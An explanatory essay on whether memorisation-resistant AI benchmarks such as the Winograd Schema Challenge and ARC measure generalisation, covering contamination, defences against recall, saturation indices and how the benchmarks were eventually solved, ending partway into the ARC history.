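# Whether memorisation-resistant benchmarks measure generalisation, and how long they stay unsolved

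## How a benchmark can resist memorisation, and what counts as solving it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Exams and puzzles work well as benchmarks if the system has not already seen them. But language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks, often with their answers. Some researchers have therefore built tests that a system should not be able to pass from memory. The best known are the Winograd schemas of 2011, short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. For years, both were examples of what machines could not do. Systems have since passed them, and people have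 argued about what that shows.

A model can get a high score on a benchmark in three ways. Suppose a school arithmetic test asks how many plums a girl has left if she starts with 14 and gives away 5. The model may answer 9 because its training data contained that question or a near copy. This is memorisation, and the presence of test items or their answers in the training data is called contamination. The model may also answer 9 because its developers knew what the test looked like and trained it on a hundred thousand similar questions, which is targeted training. Or it may have learned subtraction from quite different material and applied it here. This is generalisation, meaning success on tasks that differ from those in training. The score is the same in all three cases.

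Researchers who study contamination usually object to recall but not to targeted training. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts training on the test items, or on text made from them, as contamination, but not training on other material from the same domain. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named the permitted practice "training on the test task". They said it is not malpractice, but showed that it distorts comparisons between models. One model may outrank another because its developers trained it more on the task, and the same training may partly explain an ability that seems to emerge as models grow.

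Some developers check their own training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near duplicates and items with similar meaning. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports a larger audit, of about six million examples from 309 training tasks, and distinguishes leaked test items from training tasks that are merely related to a benchmark. A clean result from such an audit makes recall unlikely, but it doesn't rule out targeted training, which the audit does not look for.

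### How far a system generalises

Chollet distinguished three degrees of generalisation. *Local* generalisation is success on new examples of a task the system already knows, as when a program trained on thousands of handwritten digits reads a 7 in a stranger's handwriting. *Broad* generalisation covers a family of tasks, including situations nobody planned for. A household robot would show it by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, with a machine its designers had not thought of. *Extreme* generalisation covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. The same robot would show it by working out how to mend a clock using only a general grasp of parts and how they fit together.

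Chollet also distinguished between tasks that are new only to the system and tasks that are new to its developer as well. Suppose a puzzle test includes mirror images. A developer who knows this writes a routine that flips grids, or trains the system on ten thousand flipped grids. Each test puzzle is still new to the system, but the developer anticipated this type of puzzle and did much of the reasoning in advance. Now suppose that another puzzle involves coloured blocks that fall until they hit something, and that the developer did not anticipate this and the training data included nothing similar. A system that solves this puzzle shows what Chollet called developer-aware generalisation, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developer had prepared for.

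His formal measure of intelligence, which rates how efficiently a system acquires new skills, builds on the same idea. With enough training data or hand-built knowledge, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, and the task score does not show how much of that skill came from either source.

### Four defences against recall

The simplest defence is to keep the test items hidden, since a model cannot recall items that were never published. But this protection weakens even if no item leaks, because each reported score reveals a little about the items. If a team adds one rule to its program, for sliding shapes to the left, and its score on 100 hidden puzzles rises from 30 to 31, it learns that one of them probably involves such a slide. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts Blum and Hardt's result that, over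 many such rounds, a developer can overfit a private test without ever seeing it, fitting the test's quirks instead of the ability it is meant to measure. ARC's organisers ran into this problem. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimated that competitions between 2020 and 2024 had disclosed some 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

There is a little statistical evidence on secrecy too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 language benchmarks and found that the top models' scores had bunched together about as much on private tests as on public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

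Another defence is to write new items, but it is hard to know that they are new. Chollet and colleagues concede that some of the original ARC puzzles were simple enough to overlap with patterns found elsewhere. For a later version made of small games, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, describes a practical test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a sensible way to compare the games with each other, but nobody can run it against everything in a model's training data. New items also stay new only until people publish them or use them heavily.

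When new material is published regularly, as with yearly mathematics contests, a tester can limit the test to items dated after the model's training data ends. The tester must rely on the developer to state that date correctly and to count any later rounds of training, and must keep the model off the web during the test. Contest writers may also unknowingly rework old problems. And the protection lapses with the next model. The 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination were new to any model whose data ended in 2024, but by October 2026 *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* included them among the tests it screened its training tasks for overlap with.

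The remaining defence is to alter old items or generate new ones from a template, so that a question about a girl with 14 plums becomes one about a boy with 23 marbles who gives away 8. A model that has only memorised the answer 9 will then fail, but the question's structure is unchanged, and a model can memorise that too. A developer who obtains the generator, or writes a similar one, can produce unlimited practice questions. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, the 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 in how closely their top scores had bunched together (p = 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten).

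All four defences make it unlikely that a system has seen a particular question, but they don't hide the kind of question, which is usually public because entrants need sample items. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions with a program, train on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat the process. The foundation describes this loop in *ARC-AGI-3* and estimates that it can produce millions of tasks, at least where a program can check the answers. With that many practice tasks, a hidden item will closely resemble several of them. Success may then need only local generalisation, even though no item has leaked and all four defences have held. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, judged that something like this was happening to the first two versions of their benchmark, by accident or on purpose, but acknowledged that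 they could not measure how much it helped.

The foundation advises other test designers to make the hidden items differ in kind from anything they publish. That helps a good deal, until repeated testing reveals what the new kinds are. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) takes another approach, which assumes that developers prepare and tries to even out the preparation by having the tester train every model on the task before comparing them. The ranking then depends less on which models had already practised. This method usually relies on a training set, and the same model can perform quite differently depending on which set is used. The 2026 paper tries to avoid this problem by doing without a training set. That seems a reasonable fix for ranking models, but the method still cannot test developer-aware generalisation, because the task is no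 longer new after the practice.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Many testers divide their items by who may see them. Anyone can see the public set. Testers don't publish the semi-private set, but they do send it to outside companies' models. They neither publish the private set nor send it to those models. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

The middle category exists because AI companies run their strongest models on their own servers without releasing them. In a contest, entrants can submit code for the organisers to run on the hidden items. To test a commercial model, the organisers must send each item to the company through an API, a connection that takes in a request and returns the model's reply. If the company keeps its logs and later trains on them, the item enters the next model's training data. The tester sends no answers, but this gives limited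 protection because the log also holds the model's own attempt, and anyone who reads the item can solve it.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep any of the data, leaves web search off during tests, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It acknowledges that some leakage is still possible over time. Requiring these agreements can also prevent a model from being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because of a data-retention requirement.

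The policy also treats a narrowing gap between a system's public and semi-private scores as a warning sign. Some gap is expected because developers can practise on the public items, so if it narrows over the years, the semi-private items may have leaked. This sign is hard to interpret because the gap would also narrow if models became good enough to solve nearly everything in both sets. Interpreting it also requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation's own documents on ARC-AGI-3 contradict each other on this. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

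### Saturation and lifetime

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues require that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be near the highest level the test seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Saturation does not depend on human performance, because two models may both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

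Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅ on a test of n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The paper divides by √n instead of the usual n so that a few very large tests do not dominate. S runs from 0 to 1, and the paper classes values of 0.7 or above as high or very high. On a test of 400 items, with the best model at 90% and the fifth at 85%, SE is about 0.10, R about 0.48 and S about 0.79. If the fifth model scores 70% instead, S drops to 0.07.

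The index can be high even when every model fails the test, which is an acknowledged limitation. If the best model scores 3% and the fifth scores 1%, S is 0.81, so the index has to be read alongside the scores. The results also depend on the choice of √n. Replacing it with n keeps the benchmarks in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The finding that 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation is therefore a rough count. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a much simpler threshold, 80% accuracy by any model, and found that 27 of 52 benchmarks had passed it. The two proportions are close, but they measure different things.

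A benchmark's lifetime is the time from its release to a stated finishing line. Both the start date and the finishing line need to be chosen carefully. A hypothetical test has 200 puzzles, on which the average person scores 65% and an expert 95%. Hardly anyone tries it for the first four years, then a sponsor offers a prize and teams start working on it seriously. The best score reaches 65% six years after release, 85% after six and a half years, and 95% after seven and a half. Nine years after release, it is 98%.

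| Finishing line | Years from release | Years from first serious attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average person (65%) | 6 | 2 |
| 85% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Expert (95%) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Full marks (100%) | more than 9 | more than 5 |

The same scores therefore give the benchmark a lifetime of two years if it is counted from the prize to the average person's score, or more than nine if it is counted from release to full marks. A writer can choose whichever count makes progress look fast or the benchmark look durable.

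Each threshold for solving a benchmark is a little less firm than the table suggests. A human baseline depends on how the testers combine their results. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that every task was solved by at least two people, that 75% of human attempts succeeded when they grouped the results by task, and that people solved 66% of the individual test grids they attempted. A system scoring 70% would be above the 66% figure but below the other two. The 85% threshold is a convention, which ARC Prize used for the Grand Prize in its 2025 contest. A perfect score may be out of reach because of errors in the answer key. If the key has two mistakes among the 200 puzzles, a system that solves every puzzle correctly scores 99%, and one that scores 100% has probably seen the key.

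Release is the right starting date for measuring how long no machine had passed the test, but a poor one for judging how hard the test was, because almost nobody tried it during four of the years in the example. Counting from the first serious attempts corrects for that, provided one defines a serious attempt beforehand, for example by requiring a prize or a minimum number of teams. Otherwise one can choose the date afterwards to get the lifetime one wants.

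## The Winograd Schema Challenge, 2011 to 2019

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He objected that the Turing test rewards deception, since a program can dodge questions with jokes and changes of subject, and that two judges may disagree about the same transcript. He wanted short questions with definite answers that would be obvious to any English-speaking adult but that no program could look up.

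In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, developed the idea with examples such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to work out what "it" refers to, which here is the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about councillors and demonstrators. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

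A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong. Over many schemas it does no better than chance, and neither does any other rule that ignores the switched word.

A rule that uses the switched word can still succeed if that word goes more naturally with one of the two nouns. Levesque and his co-authors gave the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. "Fast" and "racecar" often appear together, so they advised changing the racecar to a delivery truck. They expected word statistics to be of little help once such cases were removed, because the two switched words tend to appear in similar contexts but require different answers. A program would need to know that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small. They called these questions "Google-proof",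 provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web. The published schemas, which came with answers, were samples, and the real test was to use a hidden set.

### The 2016 competition

Schemas were hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and that many promising sentences had no usable twin. When the software company Nuance Communications sponsored a competition with a $25,000 prize, the organisers therefore split it into two rounds. The first used 60 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, mostly from existing books and articles and without twins. Only entrants who scored at least 90% would reach the second round, which would use real schemas. To choose the material, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd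 Schema Challenge 2016*, tested a larger collection on 21 people and kept the items on which people agreed most reliably. Across the collection, people's answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time.

Four teams entered six systems in the 2016 challenge. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best score was 48%, which rose to 58% (35 of 60) after the organisers corrected some punctuation in the input files. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so the expected score from random guessing was 44%, according to IEEE Spectrum. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new sentences.

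Nobody qualified for the second round, so the competition never used a Winograd schema. The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but did not hold it. By 2019 Nuance had ended its sponsorship and the prize was no longer offered, according to the competition's Commonsense Reasoning website.

### From guessing to 90%

Levesque and his co-authors thought the approach most likely to succeed was to write common-sense knowledge as formal rules and have a program reason with them. Several early systems did this, but they had trouble translating sentences and background facts into the same formal language. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person did the translation, and fewer than 50% when software did it.

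Language models made the translation unnecessary. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, put each candidate in the pronoun's place and compared the probabilities that a language model gave to the results. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences is a little unfair, because it favours whichever candidate is the more common word. They generally got better results by scoring only what follows the candidate c:

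Score(c) = P(words after c | words before c, then c)

For the trophy sentence, the program compares how probable "is too big" is after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase", and chooses the noun that makes the phrase more probable. A group of models using this method scored 63.7% on the 273 published schemas that had become the standard test, where guessing gives 50%. In 2019 OpenAI's larger model GPT-2 scored 70.7% with the same method.

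BERT, a Google model that reads the words on both sides of a gap, allowed a different method. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities BERT gave each candidate as the missing word. The paper first fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further, on pronoun questions written by students and on a large set of similar, automatically generated sentences. This brought the score to 72.5% in May 2019.

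Accuracy reached 90% in November 2019, eight years after Levesque's proposal but only 17 months after Trinh and Le's paper. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) used RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They filled the gap with each candidate in turn. Instead of comparing word probabilities, they used thousands of marked answers to train a classifier on top of the model to judge which version was right. RoBERTa scored 83.1% after training on the students' questions and 90.1% after training on more than 40,000 questions from WinoGrande, a new collection in the style of the schemas.

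Whether 90.1% counts as a pass depends on the human baseline. The competition had required a score of at least 90% and no more than five points below the human score. RoBERTa would pass against the 92.1% that one study of human performance on the schemas found, but not against the 96.5% that Sakaguchi and colleagues got by taking the majority answer of three people on each question.

RoBERTa was trained on 40,000 practice questions, but the challenge was meant to test programs said to handle pronouns in general, not programs trained specifically for it. Such training can't fully explain the high scores, because in 2020 OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 88.3% without any fine-tuning on schemas. GPT-3's training data might have included the answers, which had been online for years. Exposure to the answers can't fully explain the high scores either, because in 2019 a group of RoBERTa models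 scored 89.0% on a version of the test whose items came from an unreleased collection. Those models had been trained on similar questions, however, so neither result rules out both targeted training and exposure to the answers.

The form of the question also affected the scores. In that same version, the test gave a sentence and asked whether a second sentence, such as "The demonstrators feared violence," followed from it. Systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. When researchers turned the items back into a choice between two nouns and added training questions, BERT reached 74.7%. Part of the sudden rise in 2019 therefore came from asking the questions in a form that suited the models.

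### Shortcuts in the schemas

Some word associations remained in the schemas despite efforts to exclude them. In one schema a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker must get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Human annotators found 37 such sentences among the 273. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) tested a group of ten language models of the kind that Trinh and Le had used. The models scored 91.9% on the 37 sentences and 56.8% on the rest, so about half of their advantage over guessing came from the 37.

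The same researchers also swapped the candidates. In "Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't available", "he" is George, so after the swap the answer should be Paul. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) notes that this works for 131 of the schemas, but not for the trophy one, since a suitcase doesn't go inside a trophy. On the swapped sentences, the accuracy of the group of ten models fell almost to chance. Their answers had depended largely on the candidate words themselves, and much less on their roles in the sentence. The largest GPT-2 model available at the time did better overall, but its accuracy also dropped significantly after the swap.

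Word associations explain much less of RoBERTa's score. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained Sakaguchi and colleagues' model, which scored 89.7% on 272 of the sentences and 89.5% when they left out the ones with an association. When they gave credit for a schema only if the model answered both twins correctly, the score fell to 79.4%. Independent guesses would score 25% under this rule.

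The fall of about ten points reflects 28 mistakes, each in a different one of the 136 pairs. In those 28 pairs, the model gave the same answer to both sentences, even though the switched word should have changed it. In the other 108, about four in five, its answer changed correctly. The model therefore responded to the switched word in most pairs, although this doesn't show that it did so by reasoning about trophies and suitcases.

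Elazar and colleagues also removed the two candidates from the sentence, which should have made the question unanswerable. A model still got both twins right 40% of the time, and 34% when the researchers also left out the known associations. So the schemas contained other clues that people had missed. This analysis covered models trained on labelled examples, and Kocijan and colleagues point out that it does not apply to later systems such as GPT-3 that did well without that training.

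### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande because they suspected the original schemas overstated what models could do. They paid online workers to write 38,000 pairs of questions, and gave them random articles from a how-to website to vary the topics. Other workers checked the questions and rejected those with unclear answers or obvious word associations, which left about 53,000 questions.

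Some clues are too faint for a person to notice in a single question. One pair had William climbing beginner walls and Jason climbing advanced ones "because he was very weak", or strong. A model can answer by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description, and this pattern recurred across many questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote a filter called AfLite to find such patterns:

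1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discard those, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from these numbers, and test each one on the questions it was not trained on.
3. Find the questions for which at least 75% of the predictions were right, and delete the 500 with the highest scores.
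4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion.

The classifiers can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers. If they repeatedly get a question right, its answer is easy to recover from the model's numbers, which the filter treats as a sign of a shortcut. The filter kept 12,282 questions. On the test portion, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. Given only the words around the gap, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance.

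AfLite can remove only patterns that appear in the embeddings of one 2019 model, RoBERTa, and that simple classifiers can use. A later model may exploit others. The filter also can't distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning, so it might have removed a question that RoBERTa had worked out properly. It also missed some ordinary associations. Kocijan and colleagues found a surviving question about which of two men had terrible nerves, the one with bipolar disorder or the one with anxiety. Another was about whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, in a sentence that had already mentioned "square tablecloths".

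The filter also weakened the protection that came from pairing. It often deleted one twin and kept the other, and by Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions had no twin. On those questions, a rule that ignores the switched word can be right more than half the time.

Filtering the test items does not stop models from improving by training on similar questions. RoBERTa scored 50.4% after training on 160 questions, 67.6% after 2,558 and 79.1% after 40,938. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. But by 2021 a different model, UNICORN, had come close to human accuracy, with a score of about 91%. It was built on Google's larger T5 model and trained on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions.

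### The authors' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, conclude that the challenge met two of its three aims. Its questions were easy for people and its answers easy to mark, but it did not adequately measure common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to do the same. The schemas also covered only part of common sense. Just one, for example, involved reasoning about what one person knows about another's beliefs. Successful systems often failed when other researchers asked them to choose the right explanation for an answer.

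Some people had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Two months later the computer scientist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the retrospective's first author, was a graduate student when he and his colleagues raised BERT's accuracy to 72.5%.

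The retrospective also claims that the language models of its day lacked reliable common sense. The evidence for this is mistakes that GPT-3 and similar systems made between 2020 and 2022, so extending the claim to any later model requires new evidence. The criticism of the test doesn't depend on those mistakes, because a system could pass the test by methods that would fail on other common-sense problems. Current models are much stronger than those systems, and we can't learn much about them from the original schemas, which are too easy and have been public for too long.

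## The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, 2019 to mid-2024

In November 2019, RoBERTa reached 90% on the Winograd schemas after training on 40,000 similar questions. The same month, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC, a set of 1,000 grid puzzles that each follow their own rule. Chollet hoped the test would make training on similar questions useless, and he based its design on the paper's formal measure of intelligence.

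### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

The last three terms are shares of a solution, meaning the shortest program that performs the task at a chosen level of skill.

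- **w** is the value that the assessor places on reaching that level.
- **GD**, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that a system can't get from the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is near 0 if the test closely resembles the training and near 1 if the training hardly helps.
- **P**, for priors, is the share that the system had before any training.
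- **E**, for experience, is the share that the training data offers and the system does not yet have. If the system fails to learn something the first time, it counts again the next time it comes up.

The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could bring a system to the chosen level.

Suppose two programs learn a board game equally well from the same lessons, each with a GD of 0.6 and a w of 1. The first starts with little built-in knowledge (P = 0.1) and gains a moderate amount from the lessons (E = 0.3), so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second program's developer wrote most of the strategy into it (P = 0.9, E = 0.1), so it scores only 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6. The first scores higher because less of its skill came from its developer.

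Nobody can calculate this score for a real system. A task's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that solves it, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. Compressing a known solution gives only an upper limit. Even a rough estimate of the score would require knowing all the relevant priors a system started with, which Chollet considered generally impractical to measure. The score also depends on which tasks the assessor includes and how they are weighted.

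One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, questions its definition. The speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. This doubt matters less for the benchmark, which could be a good test of learning even if intelligence includes more than that.

ARC is a practical substitute for the formula. Chollet designed it to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for all test-takers, without measuring either, and the score is the number of puzzles solved. He acknowledged that ARC does not quantify how much generalisation each puzzle requires, and that he had not established its validity as a test of intelligence.

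### The puzzles

An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must produce the whole output grid, including its size, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solvers had three attempts at each test grid in 2020 and two in later contests.

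Here is a small made-up task in the same format. As in the data files, 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
input       output     input       output     input       output

0 0 0 0 0   0 2        2 2 0 0 0   1 1 1      0 0 0 0 0   ?
0 2 0 0 0   0 2        0 0 0 0 0   0 0 1      4 0 0 3 3
0 2 0 0 1   2 2        0 0 1 1 1              0 0 0 3 0
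0 2 2 0 1              0 0 1 0 0              0 0 0 3 0
0 0 0 0 0              0 0 0 0 0              0 0 0 0 0
```

Each input contains two shapes and each output contains one. The first output shows the red shape, which was on the left, and the second shows the blue shape, which was on the right, so neither colour nor position decides which shape to keep. Both times it is the larger one. It has also changed: the foot of the red L points right in the input and left in the output, so the rule includes a left-to-right mirror image. The blue shape confirms this. In the test grid the larger shape is green, with a bar at the top pointing right. The answer is that shape with the bar pointing left:

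```
3 3
0 3
0 3
```

To solve this, a person needs to know what a shape is, which of two is larger and what a mirror does. Chollet tried to limit ARC to knowledge of this sort, which he called core knowledge. He took the idea from developmental psychologists, who think people are born with it or acquire it very early. It has four parts:

- **Objects.** Touching cells can form one thing, which stays the same thing when it moves and can push or block others.
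- **Goals.** A change can look like something done on purpose, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- **Numbers.** This covers counting, and comparing or sorting small quantities.
- **Geometry and topology.** This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside.

The tasks involve no language and no facts about the world, so a model trained on most of the internet should have little advantage. Chollet also wrote them by hand, so developers had no generator to copy. He published 800 tasks, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. A system that had memorised all 800 would still have to find a new rule for each hidden task.

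But the hidden rules share many elements with the public ones, such as objects that move, fall, rotate or change colour, so a developer can still prepare for them. Chollet himself sketched a solver that would use a small programming language for describing changes to grids, search for programs that fit the demonstrations, and prefer the simplest.

### Searching for a program

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and used 100 of the hidden tasks. The winner, who competed as icecuber, wrote a program similar to the one in Chollet's sketch. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, obtained the code and described its method, which went roughly like this:

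1. The author wrote 142 grid operations by hand. One split a grid into its background and its separate objects, others rotated or reflected a grid, and another picked out the object with the most coloured cells.
2. For each new task, the program applied operations to the demonstration inputs one after another, feeding the result of each into the next. Such a sequence is called a pipeline.
3. It looked for pipelines that turned the demonstration inputs into the correct outputs.
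4. It ran successful pipelines on the test input and submitted up to three answers.

A three-step pipeline can solve the made-up task by splitting the grid into objects, taking the largest, and reflecting it. A pipeline that reflected the red object instead would reproduce the first demonstration but fail on the second, so the program would reject it.

The program did better when it also worked on altered copies of the demonstrations, such as copies with the colours changed or the grids flipped across the diagonal. A diagonal flip turns columns into rows, so an operation written only for rows could handle columns too.

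The 142 operations can form about 2.9 million three-step pipelines and 407 million four-step ones, so the program had to use rules of thumb to decide which to try. If a task required an operation the author had not thought of, and no combination of the others could imitate it, more searching would not help.

The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. The runner-up, which had 50 operations and improved its pipelines by a process modelled on natural selection, solved 19%. Together the two programs solved about 31%, so each solved many tasks that the other missed. According to Moskvichev and colleagues, this was still the highest score on the private set in April 2023. *ARC-AGI-3* describes program search as the dominant approach for three years after the contest.

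Chollet's formula would count the 142 operations against the winning program, because its author supplied them as priors, but the benchmark score makes no deduction for them. The winner seems to have recognised this problem, and wrote that the solution did not feel like a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Chollet and colleagues later reported that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one of the 2020 entries. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search, trying large numbers of candidate programs. The benchmark's creators concluded that enough computing power might solve nearly half of the tasks without the efficient reasoning they wanted to test.

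No program scored 49%, though. The pooled score counts a task as solved if any entry got it right, whereas a real contestant has to choose among conflicting answers without knowing which is correct. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky. The finding is still a serious problem for the test, because a team could have raised its score much higher just by adding operations and computers.

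Search worked so well partly because many rules were short. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that most of the original tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning. More than 90% of systems solved tasks that applied one simple change to the whole grid, but fewer than 10% solved those that required several steps.

### How well people do

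Chollet intended the puzzles to be easy for people, but at first there was little evidence that they were. He relied on three testers for his 2019 paper. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but that nobody measured an official human baseline for those tasks under consistent conditions. In 2021, researchers at New York University gave 95 people ten tasks each, drawn from 40 of the public training tasks, and the participants solved about 84% of the tasks they were given.

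LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study, *H-ARC*, covering all 800 public tasks. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Most participants received five tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten to twelve people tried each task.

| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
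| Average person, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average person, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Solved by at least one person, three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The bottom row treats the participants as a panel, which gets credit for a task if any member solves it. The panel's score can be much higher than the average person's. If one person in four can solve a puzzle, the average score on it is 25%, but a group of ten has a 94% chance of including someone who can. So "people can solve 99% of ARC" and "people solve 64% of ARC" can both be true, because nearly every task is possible for some ordinary person, but one such person solves 64% on average.

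The averages are also uncertain because 242 of the 946 participants in the evaluation part of the study left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average would have been 55.9% if these people had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Performance also varied widely, with about a third of participants solving every evaluation task they tried and about a sixth solving none. The study paid $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, so some people may not have tried very hard.

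Later writers have sometimes confused the training and public evaluation sets. Vahdati and colleagues say that the average worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks, but the figures in the original study were 64% for those tasks and 76% for the easier training tasks.

By early 2024 the best programs scored about 34% on the private tasks, well below the average worker's 64% on the public evaluation set. The programs did trail the average worker, but nobody had measured by how much, because the two scores come from different tasks. Chollet and colleagues say that the public evaluation set has generally turned out to be easier than the private one, so the average worker would probably have scored below 64% on the private tasks.

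Moskvichev and colleagues tested people and machines on the same items. They wrote 160 tasks, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", which were easier than Chollet's. Averaged over the concepts, people scored 91%, the 2020 winner 51% and the runner-up 28%. The human figure excludes 67 people who failed very simple puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical explanations, which is one reason it is higher than the human averages for the original tasks.

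The two programs had scored almost the same on the original tasks, 21% and 19% by the paper's count, but they differed by 23 points on the easier tasks. Very hard tests can hide such differences. The winner's results also varied by concept. It scored 77% on tasks about extending a line to a boundary and 23% on tasks about copying an object, while people scored at least 83% on every concept. This unevenness fits the program's design, since it could do only what its 142 operations allowed, and makes it hard to say that the program had the concepts at all.

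### What people concluded from the failure of language models

Language models did worse than the search programs. The ARC Prize Foundation later reported scores of 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that developers scaled up the basic models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same period. The same models made rapid progress on most other tests, including the Winograd schemas.

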